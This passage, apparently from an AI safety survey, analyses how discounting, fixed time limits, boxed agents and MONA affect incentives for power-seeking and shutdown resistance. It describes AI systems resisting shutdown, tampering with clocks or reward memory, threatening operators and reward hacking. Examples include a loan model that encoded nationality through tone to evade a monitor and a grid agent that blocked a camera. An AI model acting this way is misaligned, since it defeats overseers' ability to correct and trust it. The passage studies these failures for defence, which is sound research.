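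The result depends heavily on the week's delay. An AI that could take over the Earth in less than 143 hours, or just under six days, would wait. The post recommends a higher discount rate if this is a concern. It also warns that the AI might tamper with its own clock, and that an AI this impatient might never bother to think hard or improve its reasoning, in which case the test would reveal little about more capable systems.

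Commenters added that the AI would not care whether its successors discounted the future, as long as they did the right things in their first few minutes, and that it would accept a plan that made a few paperclips now and destroyed the universe tomorrow. The second objection applies to heavy discounting in general, because a low γ shrinks distant losses as much as distant gains. A low γ therefore weakens any motive to avoid slow-acting harm as well as the motive for a slow takeover.

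### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that the sacrifice is substantial. For software it might be tiny, since a system can copy its own files or leave a weakness in code it is already writing while losing hardly any output. As with the conveyor, a modest gain is enough to justify a small sacrifice. At γ = 0.9, a 50-step project that takes all of the agent's effort must permanently multiply its reward by 194 to be worthwhile, but one that takes 1% of its effort need only triple it.

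A second assumption is that discounting can shrink the gain enough, however large it is. Heavy discounting is fairly effective against size alone. At a discount rate of 35% per hour, a prize a billion times as large as an Earth's worth of paperclips would extend the AI's planning horizon by only 48 hours.

The assumption that the gain comes late is much weaker, especially for resisting shutdown. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step, and its operators will switch it off in t steps unless it stops them. If it succeeds, it keeps its routine reward from step t onwards, which is worth γᵗ/(1−γ) now. This is the most it would give up to prevent the shutdown:

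| Shutdown due in | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 10 steps | 0.002 | 3.5 | 90 |
| 100 steps | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0003 | 37 |

The robot has only its ordinary work at stake, yet at γ = 0.9 it would give up nine parcels to avoid being switched off at the next step. Heavy discounting mainly postpones this resistance. At γ = 0.9, the robot will not sacrifice even one parcel until the shutdown is 21 steps away, whereas at γ = 0.99 it would do so 458 steps ahead. Starting late might leave it too little time to resist effectively, but the delay does not help if resistance takes only a moment.

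### Thornley's Third Theorem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley studies this conflict without assuming exponential discounting. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves a theorem that undermines the hope that an agent would leave the button alone just because interfering takes time and energy.

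The theorem is about an agent whose success at each step is a number, its utility. It has four general conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available (Option Set Independence).
- It is indifferent between two histories if they have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown (Pareto Indifference).
- It can compare any two options, so it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent (Completeness).
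- If it likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third (Transitivity).

The agent must also be patient in at least one case, meaning that it would accept a loss of e at one step for a gain of k × e at a later step, and would refuse a gain of e at the earlier step if this meant a loss of l × e at the later step. Thornley proves that the agent will then give up e at the earlier step either to prevent the button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed.

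To see why, compare a history in which the agent keeps running with one in which it is shut down just before the later step. Suppose the agent prefers to keep running. Because it is patient, it likes running even better if it loses e early and gains k × e later. By transitivity, it prefers this version to shutdown, so it would give up e to stay on. Now suppose it prefers shutdown. Because it is patient, it likes running even less if it gains e early and loses l × e later. It therefore prefers shutdown to this version too, so it would give up the extra e to have someone press the button. If it is indifferent between running and shutdown, both results follow.

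For an agent that maximizes discounted reward, k and l only need to exceed the break-even ratio between the two steps. The theorem therefore covers every γ above 0 if rewards can be large enough.

Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now, which for an exponential discounter requires a γ above 0.495. Suppose running for an extra step without finding anything is worth nothing to it. Then it also prefers finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and shutting down. So it would give up 50 facts to keep the button unpressed for one more step, or 99 facts if γ = 0.99.

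Thornley says that training impatient agents, by giving them less reward for later discoveries, "seems promising". An agent with no patience at all would ignore everything after the next step, and Thornley expects it to be of little use. A more patient agent is more useful, but it is also willing to give up more reward to interfere with the button. Thornley thinks the main question for this approach is whether people can ensure that interfering always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. In the robot's case at γ = 0.9, last-minute resistance would have to make it lose more than nine parcels.

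One way to discourage the agent from interfering with the button is to train it to dislike doing so. Thornley doubts that this is enough on its own. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, such as blocking a person's path to the button, and still be willing to build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. A low γ would help with the second problem if the opportunity's rewards take time to arrive, but it would not teach the agent that building a decoy button is interference.

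### Is any γ both useful and safe?

The break-even ratio gives a simple way to calculate this trade-off. Say that an agent is useful if it will give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of m after n steps. This requires

γ > m^(−1/n).

Say that it is deterred if it will not give up the same reward for a prize of K after t steps, which requires

γ < K^(−1/t).

Some value of γ satisfies both conditions only if

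ln(m)/n > ln(K)/t.

Suppose useful work requires an agent to wait 10 steps for twice the reward. The agent will do this work only if γ is above 0.933. If seizing power takes 1,000 steps and brings a million times the reward, γ must be below 0.986 to deter the agent. Any value between these two bounds meets both conditions. If seizing power takes only 100 steps, γ must be below 0.871, and no value meets both.

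The window opens once the prize takes about 200 steps to reach. A million is about 20 doublings, and the useful work offers one doubling every 10 steps. A plan that reaches the prize in fewer than 200 steps therefore grows faster than the useful work, so any exponential discounter that accepts the work will also accept the plan.

The next table gives the shortest delay, in steps, at which a window exists for prizes of different sizes.

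| Useful work | Lowest useful γ | K = 1,000 | K = 1 million | K = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the reward after 10 steps | 0.933 | 100 | 200 | 299 |
| 10% more after 10 steps | 0.991 | 725 | 1,450 | 2,175 |
| Twice the reward after 100 steps | 0.993 | 997 | 1,994 | 2,990 |

Even when a window exists, it may be narrow. If a prize of a million takes 250 steps, γ must lie between 0.933 and 0.946. If the agent gives up only a thousandth as much for the prize, K rises from a million to a billion, the upper limit falls to 0.920, below the lower limit, and the window closes. Designers can know m and n fairly well because they choose the work, but they have to guess K and t, and t is likely to fall as the system becomes more capable.

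Whether a window exists depends only on the ratio of the two delays, so if a faster computer halves both n and t, there is still a window, although its limits move. Designers can also shorten n by rewarding intermediate progress, as the rewards for earlier items led Dreamer towards its diamond. With daily rewards, a month-long project may require only a day's patience at a time.

Seizing power may also bring rewards along the way. Forum critics of the low-γ proposal pointed out that a series of short-term plans could still be dangerous if each one brought both paperclips and more power to make them. An agent with a γ just above 0.933 will reinvest its resources whenever they grow by at least 7.2% per step. The next step's return is enough to justify each investment, so the agent never has to look far ahead, but 200 steps of such growth multiply its resources by about a million.

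### Power-seeking theorems and γ

All these calculations assume that the agent values power. Turner and colleagues argue mathematically that most goals make power valuable. They define an agent's power in a given state as the best discounted return it can get from the next step onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. They multiply this by 1−γ so that power can be compared across different values of γ.

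Suppose each state has an independent reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. A permanently switched-off agent always receives the same reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state, and remain there, can choose the better of two rewards, so its power is 2/3. Both figures are the same for every γ because the choice is available at the next step, so discounting does not reduce the advantage of options this close.

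Turner and colleagues prove different results for different values of γ, the most general of which holds for every γ from 0 to 1. If one action leads to everything a second action does, apart from the labels on the states, and to more, the first tends to be optimal. "Tends" means that among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards to the states, at least as many favor the first action as favor the second. But the larger set of options must contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing, and they concede that few environments satisfy this.

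At γ = 1, where Turner and colleagues consider long-run average reward, timing no longer matters and the conditions are much easier to meet. Their shutdown result applies to this case. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies stays on the final screen forever, while a survivor can reach thousands of other outcomes, so staying alive is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues show that the ranking of actions by power also holds for γ close enough to 1. They leave open whether the ranking by optimality does too, and only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

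Heavy discounting can remove an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown, but it does not make the agent favor shutdown. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off now or enter a corridor with 1,000 rooms, and can stay permanently in any room but not in the corridor. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. At γ = 1, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 1,000/1,001, because the best of 1,000 rooms is nearly always better than one shutdown state. At γ = 0, it compares shutdown only with the corridor, so it avoids shutdown with probability 1/2.

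Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems fall far short of showing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. One objection is that Turner and colleagues mostly prove results about avoiding shutdown. These results help explain why a system already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to disempower them. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too.

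Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. If the agent would enter, designers have an easy fix. It might instead see that these states are much alike and treat them as one, but then counting states reveals little about how it will treat shutdown either.

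The third objection is that reassigning rewards to states gives little evidence about which rewards an agent is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value system that favors robbery, but this does not mean Thorstad could easily have ended up with it. An AI system that learns its values from reasonably good training may likewise be unlikely to end up with most rearrangements of those values.

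This last objection seems the strongest, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They say their results describe what to expect without prior information, and that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, though this may be hard. If Thorstad is right, fewer agents will see power as a prize, so the danger that a low γ guards against is less likely. For agents that do see power as a prize, the window is unchanged.

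### Making the prize worth less

A low γ reduces the value of a delayed prize, and diminishing returns reduce the extra value of a larger one. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* combines the two by valuing the first paperclip at 1, the second at 0.5, the third at 0.25 and so on, so no number of paperclips is worth more than 2. Ten paperclips are worth 1.998. At a discount of 35% per hour, the AI prefers ten paperclips now to a universe's worth one minute later, which is worth 1.986 now. Any delay longer than just over 8 seconds is enough to make it prefer the ten. If the immediate offer is a single paperclip, however, K is 2 and the AI will wait up to 1.6 hours for the universe's worth.

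*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, recommends a smoother version for money and other resources. An agent with wealth w in dollars would have the utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a higher α makes it more averse to risk. The proposal's main example uses α = 0.01. Utility can never exceed 1, so the largest possible stakes ratio is 1 divided by the utility of the alternative. Suppose the agent's reward at each step is the utility of the money it receives then, and it can take a sure payment now or wait for a prize of $10¹⁵:

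| Payment now | Utility of payment | K with diminishing returns | Reach at γ = 0.99 | Reach if utility is proportional to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.00995 | 100.5 | 458 steps | 3,436 steps |
| $100 | 0.632 | 1.58 | 45 steps | 2,978 steps |
| $394 | 0.981 | 1.02 | 1 step | 2,841 steps |

A larger prize would lengthen only the reaches in the last column. Diminishing returns also make useful work less attractive, since $200 is worth only 1.37 times as much as $100. The agent needs a γ above 0.969 to wait 10 steps for the $200. But if γ is below 0.995, it will take $100 now over a prize of any size 100 steps away. An agent with a γ between 0.969 and 0.995 will therefore do the useful work but not wait for the distant prize. Without diminishing returns, there was no such window at 100 steps for a prize of a million.

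*Risk-Averse AIs* relies mainly on the chance that a rebellion fails. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would end up with nothing if it failed. If its utility is proportional to its resources, only an offer of more than half the universe will keep it loyal. If it is instead risk-averse, with α = 0.01, about $394 is enough, even if it sees only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% per year, this is about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of payment, $82 would be enough.

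No payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay. According to the proposal, extremely powerful systems may reach this point, so the hope is to make deals with weaker ones first. These weaker systems could, for example, admit to having the wrong goals or do safety research. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because the AI might then prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a larger but less certain wage. Too much impatience has a similar effect, as with the AI that grabbed 10 paperclips during its test.

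When this kind of risk aversion is combined with a low γ, it matters whether the discount applies to money or to utility. *Risk-Averse AIs* defines wealth to include the present discounted value of future payments, so the discount applies to the money before diminishing returns do. At γ = 0.99, a certain $10¹⁵ in 2,000 steps has a present value of about $1.9 million. Its utility is almost exactly 1, so the AI prefers it to $394 now. If the discount applied to utility instead, the same prize would have a discounted utility of about two billionths, and the AI would take the $394. A designer who wants delay to deter the AI even from a certain prize should therefore discount utility rather than money.

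## Fixed time limits compared with discounting

A designer who relies on a low γ has to guess how large a prize might be and how soon the agent could reach it, because any γ above 0 leaves some weight on rewards at every date. With a hard cutoff, the designer doesn't need to guess the prize's size. Rewards after the cutoff have zero weight, so a later prize of size K is worth K × 0 = 0 to the agent, however large K is.

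### Zero weight and small weight

An agent with a fixed limit of 100 steps gives full weight to rewards in those steps, counting the present one, and no weight to later rewards. Its weights add up to 100, the same total as for a discounted agent with γ = 0.99, but the two agents treat distant prizes very differently. The table shows how large a prize must be to match a reward of 1 now.

| Delay in steps | Hard cutoff after 100 steps | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
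|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.7 | 194 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| 100 | no prize is enough | 2.7 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | no prize is enough | 23,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

Within its time limit, the agent is more patient than either discounting agent. It will give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 1.01 in 99 steps, but it ignores any reward in 100 steps, however large.

A hard cutoff is the same for every choice, including near-ties, unlike the cutoff that bounded rewards produce. An agent whose options differ only after the limit is indifferent between them, so it has no motive to choose or avoid the harmful one.

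Some time limits move forward as the agent acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines an agent that keeps acting indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. Holtman sees three safety benefits. The agent never invests in abilities that pay off after more than N steps, which makes it easier to oversee. Mistakes in how its reward function values the far future have no immediate effect. And if people had to fight it, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

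Lattimore and Hutter's constant-horizon agents work the same way, and their plans are inconsistent over time. Suppose such an agent can harvest a crop once, and the crop is worth 1 now and gains 0.01 per step. With N = 10, the agent plans to harvest at the last step within its horizon. At each new step the horizon moves one step later, so the agent postpones the harvest and never collects the crop. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 would harvest immediately.

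### Objectives that end on a date

A fixed end date avoids this problem because each date keeps the same weight as time passes. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests one for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility would fall to zero at a set time and stay there. Deceiving people takes time to plan and more time to bring any benefit, so an oracle whose utility ends before that gains nothing from it. It might even describe a scheme it had no time to use, if doing so gave it utility now.

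The proposal depends on a reliable clock. If the objective uses a clock reading, an agent can gain extra time to earn utility by slowing the clock, so tampering becomes worthwhile within the limit. The post suggests special hardware based on a physical process that the agent cannot alter, such as radioactive decay.

Another forum proposal was an agent that would maximize the money in a bank account for one day and then maximize the probability of shutting itself off. A commenter replied that this agent is not short-sighted, because it only changes goals at a set time, and that the surest way for it to stay off might be to end the world so that nobody could switch it back on. The proposer answered that the agent would be rewarded for shutting off, not for staying off, and would gain little from drastic measures if the switch were easy to reach.

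That answer works best while money still counts. Once the day is over, nothing competes with the shutdown goal, so raising the probability of success from 0.9999 to 0.99999 could justify a lot of effort. The proposer tried to limit this by making the shutdown reward shrink with time. A space probe launched ten years earlier would broadcast the time with a cryptographic signature to stop the agent from faking the date.

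A simpler objective gives zero weight to everything after the deadline and relies on a separate mechanism to stop the agent. Holtman describes a mechanism that makes the agent do nothing after a maximum number of steps. The agent's planning model omits this mechanism, so the agent plans as if it could keep acting and has no direct incentive to prevent the stop. It may still have an indirect incentive, as Holtman shows with a stop button in the same design. In his example, a paperclip-making agent plans to threaten people into helping it, and its threats would work better if it first blocked their access to the button.

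People who run a one-day agent will probably start another copy the next day, because they will want money then too. Commenters disagreed about whether the copies would cooperate. Today's copy earns more if yesterday's set up a profitable trade, but yesterday's copy gains nothing from setting it up, and today's cannot reward it for doing so. An ideal maximizer of one day's reward would therefore not set up trades for the next copy, unless it regarded its copies' choices as linked to its own.

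A fixed end date also affects behavior just before the end. Suppose the warehouse robot can shelve two parcels in one step instead of one, but doing so burns out its motor. With 100 steps left, it would lose 99 later parcels to gain one. On the last step it has no later parcels to lose, so it burns out the motor, and the next user finds the robot broken. If the robot had no deadline and discounted exponentially, the later parcels would be worth γ/(1−γ), and it would spare the motor at any γ above 0.5.

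Before the deadline, the robot still has a reason to resist being switched off. With 100 steps left, preventing a shutdown due in 10 steps saves 90 parcels, about the same value as with discounting at γ = 0.99. Thornley's theorem applies too, because the robot is patient between any two steps before its deadline.

### The boxed myopic agent

An agent with a time limit can still take control of its own reward before time runs out. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, therefore combine a limit with physical isolation. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the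 agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. It cannot influence the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Gaining power over the outside world therefore cannot increase the reward it maximizes, even if it knows how to gain that power.

This reasoning assumes that the agent understands its situation correctly. BoMAI learns its model of the world from experience, and it might learn that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, instead of what the operator enters. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believed its reward was the stored number might try to trick the operator into having someone change that number later.

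Cohen and colleagues counter this by penalizing models according to the memory they need to simulate an episode. A model of the room alone should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's prior probability by a factor β between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalizes memory more heavily.

Their safety theorem rests on two main assumptions. One is that the true environment is among the models the agent considers. The other is that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. "Dangerous" here means that in the model, the current episode's rewards depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode can influence. (They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.)

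The proof rules out the dangerous models in two ways. The agent eventually stops using inaccurate models because their predictions fail. Accurate but dangerous models need more memory than the true model, so a strong enough penalty makes the agent unlikely to keep returning to them. As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only safe models approaches 1.

The theorem does not establish how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. As evidence for the memory assumption, they report that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea but is far from showing that every dangerous model needs more memory than the true one.

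A second theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. But the algorithm would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives, so no computer could run it. Even a practical version could affect the world only through what the operator remembers and does after leaving. The operator would also have to reward a long-term plan before seeing whether it worked, so the agent would have an incentive to make its plans convincing rather than correct.

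Within the episode, the agent could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. Cohen and colleagues think this threat is weak, because the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. Preventing it this way depends on the operator recognizing which actions would serve the agent's threat.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", shortens the time limit to a single step and lets the agent act outside a sealed room. Training scores each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. Later rewards don't affect that score. This is equivalent to setting γ = 0, where discounting and a hard cutoff are the same.

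MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward reinforces the earlier actions that made it possible, but under MONA a hack's success does not reinforce the actions that prepared for it. The overseer need not recognize the hack, as long as the preparation looks no better than an honest alternative.

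Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same reward signals for both methods. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often repeated one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

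In the second environment, a language model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

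The ordinary agent scored higher than this without alerting the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and collect two rewards. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the researchers varied how many steps the agent optimized over. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some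 horizons it still performed well without hacking.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for neural-network agents from the original project's released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behavior, while MONA ended with 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behavior. Farquhar and colleagues also used MONA to train an agent that initially always hacked, and the agent stopped hacking. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to hack, rather than just making the agent less likely to discover how.

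These results used approval that came from a perfect solution to the task. Heath replaced it with approval that simple classifiers had learned from examples. The best run again showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

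Farquhar and colleagues also tried an environment in which two agents bid in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it did not, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### The costs of MONA

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way, because MONA does not reinforce good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They proved that a MONA agent can do at least as well as an expert whose judgment supplies the approval. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and presented it as a method for much more capable ones.

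MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's developers, says that this sometimes happened and that the researchers penalized long code to prevent it. He argues that such hacks are easier to detect because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to fool people. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough to evaluate, and a more capable agent can do more in each step.

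Allowing a few steps instead of one makes an agent more capable but weakens the case for safety. With a limit of M steps, rewards beyond the limit do not directly influence the current action, but they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards within the limit. An agent may also happen to carry out the first part of a long hack because that part brings an early reward. A longer limit does not guarantee a higher return. In one small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that optimizes over one step earns 91, while one that optimizes over two earns −91.

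Google DeepMind, where Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA, lists limited planning horizons among the "safer design patterns" in its 2025 report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. These patterns can support other safety measures but are not enough on their own. The report warns that a naive version of limited horizons might produce agents incapable of long-term planning, and it suggests approval as a remedy. DeepMind is more optimistic about limited horizons than about agents that optimize less strongly, for example by taking the first action that is good enough. Those agents would perform worse at everything, whereas a short horizon need not harm performance on short tasks.

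### Approval can bring back the long term

The overseer's approval lets a MONA agent do useful long-term work, but it can also bring back the incentives that the time limit removed. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the long-run value of each action under the best policy, a one-step agent behaves exactly like an optimal agent without the limit, which includes seizing power if the best policy involves it.

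Farquhar and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the loan task. They passed each summary to a fixed decision-making model and used the reward for its decision as approval, instead of asking a model to judge the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again. They therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its observed results.

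An overseer's predictions can also mislead. Filan raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. An AI is writing a book, and an overseer judges its first paragraph. The overseer approves because they expect the finished book to sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. The approval then rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Defenders of approval-based training reply that people would reject steps that visibly lead towards a takeover. They also expect small errors in approval to do less damage than small errors in a reward that an agent maximizes over a long period. These replies seem right for plans that people can follow, but less so when an agent is good at making its steps look harmless.

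An agent that ignores everything after the end of an episode can still plan months ahead if the episode lasts that long. Carlsmith, writing about AI systems that might fake good behavior during training to gain power, also argues that long episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. Short episodes can have the same effect if they are designed to encourage long-term optimization, so keeping episodes short does not by itself make the resulting agent short-sighted.

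### Choosing between a cutoff and a low γ

A cutoff works best when designers know how soon a harmful plan could produce reward. In the earlier example, no γ made an agent both wait 10 steps for twice the reward and forgo a millionfold reward for seizing power in 100 steps. A cutoff after 50 steps produces both choices, and would still do so if the reward for seizing power were a billionfold.

The same cutoff fails completely if the agent finds a way to seize power in 40 steps, because the agent then gives the prize full weight and will pursue any prize larger than the reward it gives up. At γ = 0.9, the prize would have to be 68 times that reward. Even with only a 1% chance of succeeding within the limit, a hard-cutoff agent will try for any prize more than 100 times the reward it gives up, while an agent with γ = 0.9 would need a prize about 6,800 times as large as that reward. A low γ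 is therefore the better choice when designers are unsure how fast an agent could act but can limit the size of its rewards.

BoMAI's sealed room addresses this uncertainty by making outside power useless to the agent until the episode is over, however fast the agent is. Without such a barrier, a very capable system might do great damage within hours, which a one-day limit would not prevent. Shortening the limit also does harm if the agent's goals are good, because the agent will use up resources that people need later.

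A fixed time limit is worse than discounting when people have to live with effects that occur after the limit. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.9 gives some weight to a fire that starts ten steps from now, but an agent with a five-step limit gives it none. When work takes months to produce results, an agent with either a short limit or a low γ needs intermediate rewards or an overseer's approval, so people have to supply the foresight it lacks.

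Designers can also combine a time limit with discounting by discounting rewards within the limit and giving zero weight to everything after it, as the M-step version of MONA allows. With γ = 0.9 and a cutoff after 50 steps, a prize 40 steps away must be 68 times as large as the sacrifice to be worth pursuing, and a prize 100 steps away has no effect. But the combination discourages useful work within the limit as much as a low γ does, and, like a hard cutoff alone, it gives no weight to harm after the limit.

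## What training with a discount factor produces

A time limit or a low γ works as intended only if the agent has the objective its designers wrote down. An ideal maximizer has that objective by definition, but a trained agent may not, because training only adjusts a network's parameters in response to rewards the agent has already received. The trained agent can therefore be more or less short-sighted than γ implies.

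### How γ enters training

The simplest policy-gradient methods make each action more or less likely in proportion to the discounted return that followed it. Suppose a robot turns left and receives a reward of 100 twenty steps later. The turn gets credit for 82 of that 100 at γ = 0.99, but only 12 at γ = 0.9. Value-based methods such as Q-learning instead learn to estimate the discounted return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

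In both cases γ influences which habits, estimates and goals the network acquires. But a finished policy network does not read γ when it acts, so it need not weight an unfamiliar delayed reward by γᵗ.

### Distant rewards that leave no trace

A learning agent has to come across a prize before the prize can affect its training, whereas an ideal maximizer takes every prize into account from the start and pursues a large enough one at any distance. Suppose reaching the prize takes 30 correct choices in a row between two actions, and the agent starts out choosing at random. It will succeed about once in a billion attempts. After a million attempts it has almost certainly never received the prize, so the prize has not affected any of its updates. Training therefore has not taught the agent to pursue the prize, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.999 and however large the prize is.

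This is weak protection against an agent learning to pursue a dangerous prize. The agent can start learning after one lucky success, or from smaller rewards along the way, as Dreamer did when it learned to obtain a diamond. A system that can reason about rewards it has only read about may pursue the prize without ever having experienced it.

Errors can make an agent miss even a reward it knows about. In an early experiment, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues gave a planner a perfect model of a small environment (*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, 2017). At every step, the planner could take a reward of 4. Its other action gave nothing until the planner took it for the sixth time in a row, when it gave a reward of 1,000. The planner compared its options by sampling possible futures up to 10 steps long.

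Over 200 steps, the planner collected a total of 792 at every γ Lamont and colleagues tried up to 0.4, and 33,000 at every γ from 0.6 upwards. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two strategies, which they attribute to errors in the search. An ideal maximizer would start waiting for the 1,000 at a γ of about 0.36, so at 0.4 the planner was slightly more short-sighted than its discount factor required.

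Low discount factors cause more trouble when the agent has to learn its estimates. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) reports experiments on a chain of 50 positions where moving left was best at every γ. A learner that stored a separate estimate for each position did well at every γ. Learners that shared parameters between neighboring positions, as neural networks do on a larger scale, failed when γ was below some threshold.

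Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that learners do poorly at a low γ because the gap in value between the best action and the next best differs too much in size from one position to another. When they multiplied all rewards by 100, every gap became 100 times larger but the learners did no better, which suggests that the problem was not simply that the gaps were too small to detect. At γ = 0.5, the gap 40 positions further from the reward is about a trillion times smaller, while at γ = 0.99 it is only a third smaller. A learner with shared parameters may use its capacity on the large values near the reward and never become accurate enough to get the distant choices right.

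To fix this, they trained the agent to learn the logarithm of each value, which falls by the same amount with every step of delay. This solved the chain task at low γ. On Atari games, however, the best γ fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 25. Much lower settings of γ, such as 0.5, gave no improvement.

A high γ can make learning unstable. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of 1,000 steps and scored it on its undiscounted total reward. It did best at a γ of about 0.99. At lower values the robot was too short-sighted, and at higher values noise made learning unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found the same trade-off in agents that adjust an optimization algorithm's settings while it runs. With γ between 0.9 and 1, higher values made long-range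 planning easier but learning less stable.

Tessler and Mannor also tried keeping γ low and changing the rewards. Dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discount, so an agent that maximizes the new discounted return also maximizes the original undiscounted total. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward at step 50 becomes 194 times as large. The method works for any γ above 0 but can fail at γ = 0, where only the first reward counts. If the best and worst of three plans begin with the same move, they then have the same return, and the middle plan can't rank between them.

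In the robot experiment, a second network learned suitable rewards by comparing stretches of experience. At γ = 0.99 this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400. The gain is modest, but it suggests that changing the rewards can partly offset discounting in a trained agent, as Turner and colleagues proved for an ideal one.

### Language models

Yang and colleagues explain that designers can leave γ at its usual value of 1 for language models because every response has a finite length. The model typically gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples several attempts at the same task, compares their rewards and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The first token of a 10,000-token answer therefore gets as much credit as the last. At γ = 0.99 per token, the first token's credit would shrink by a factor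 of more than 10⁴³.

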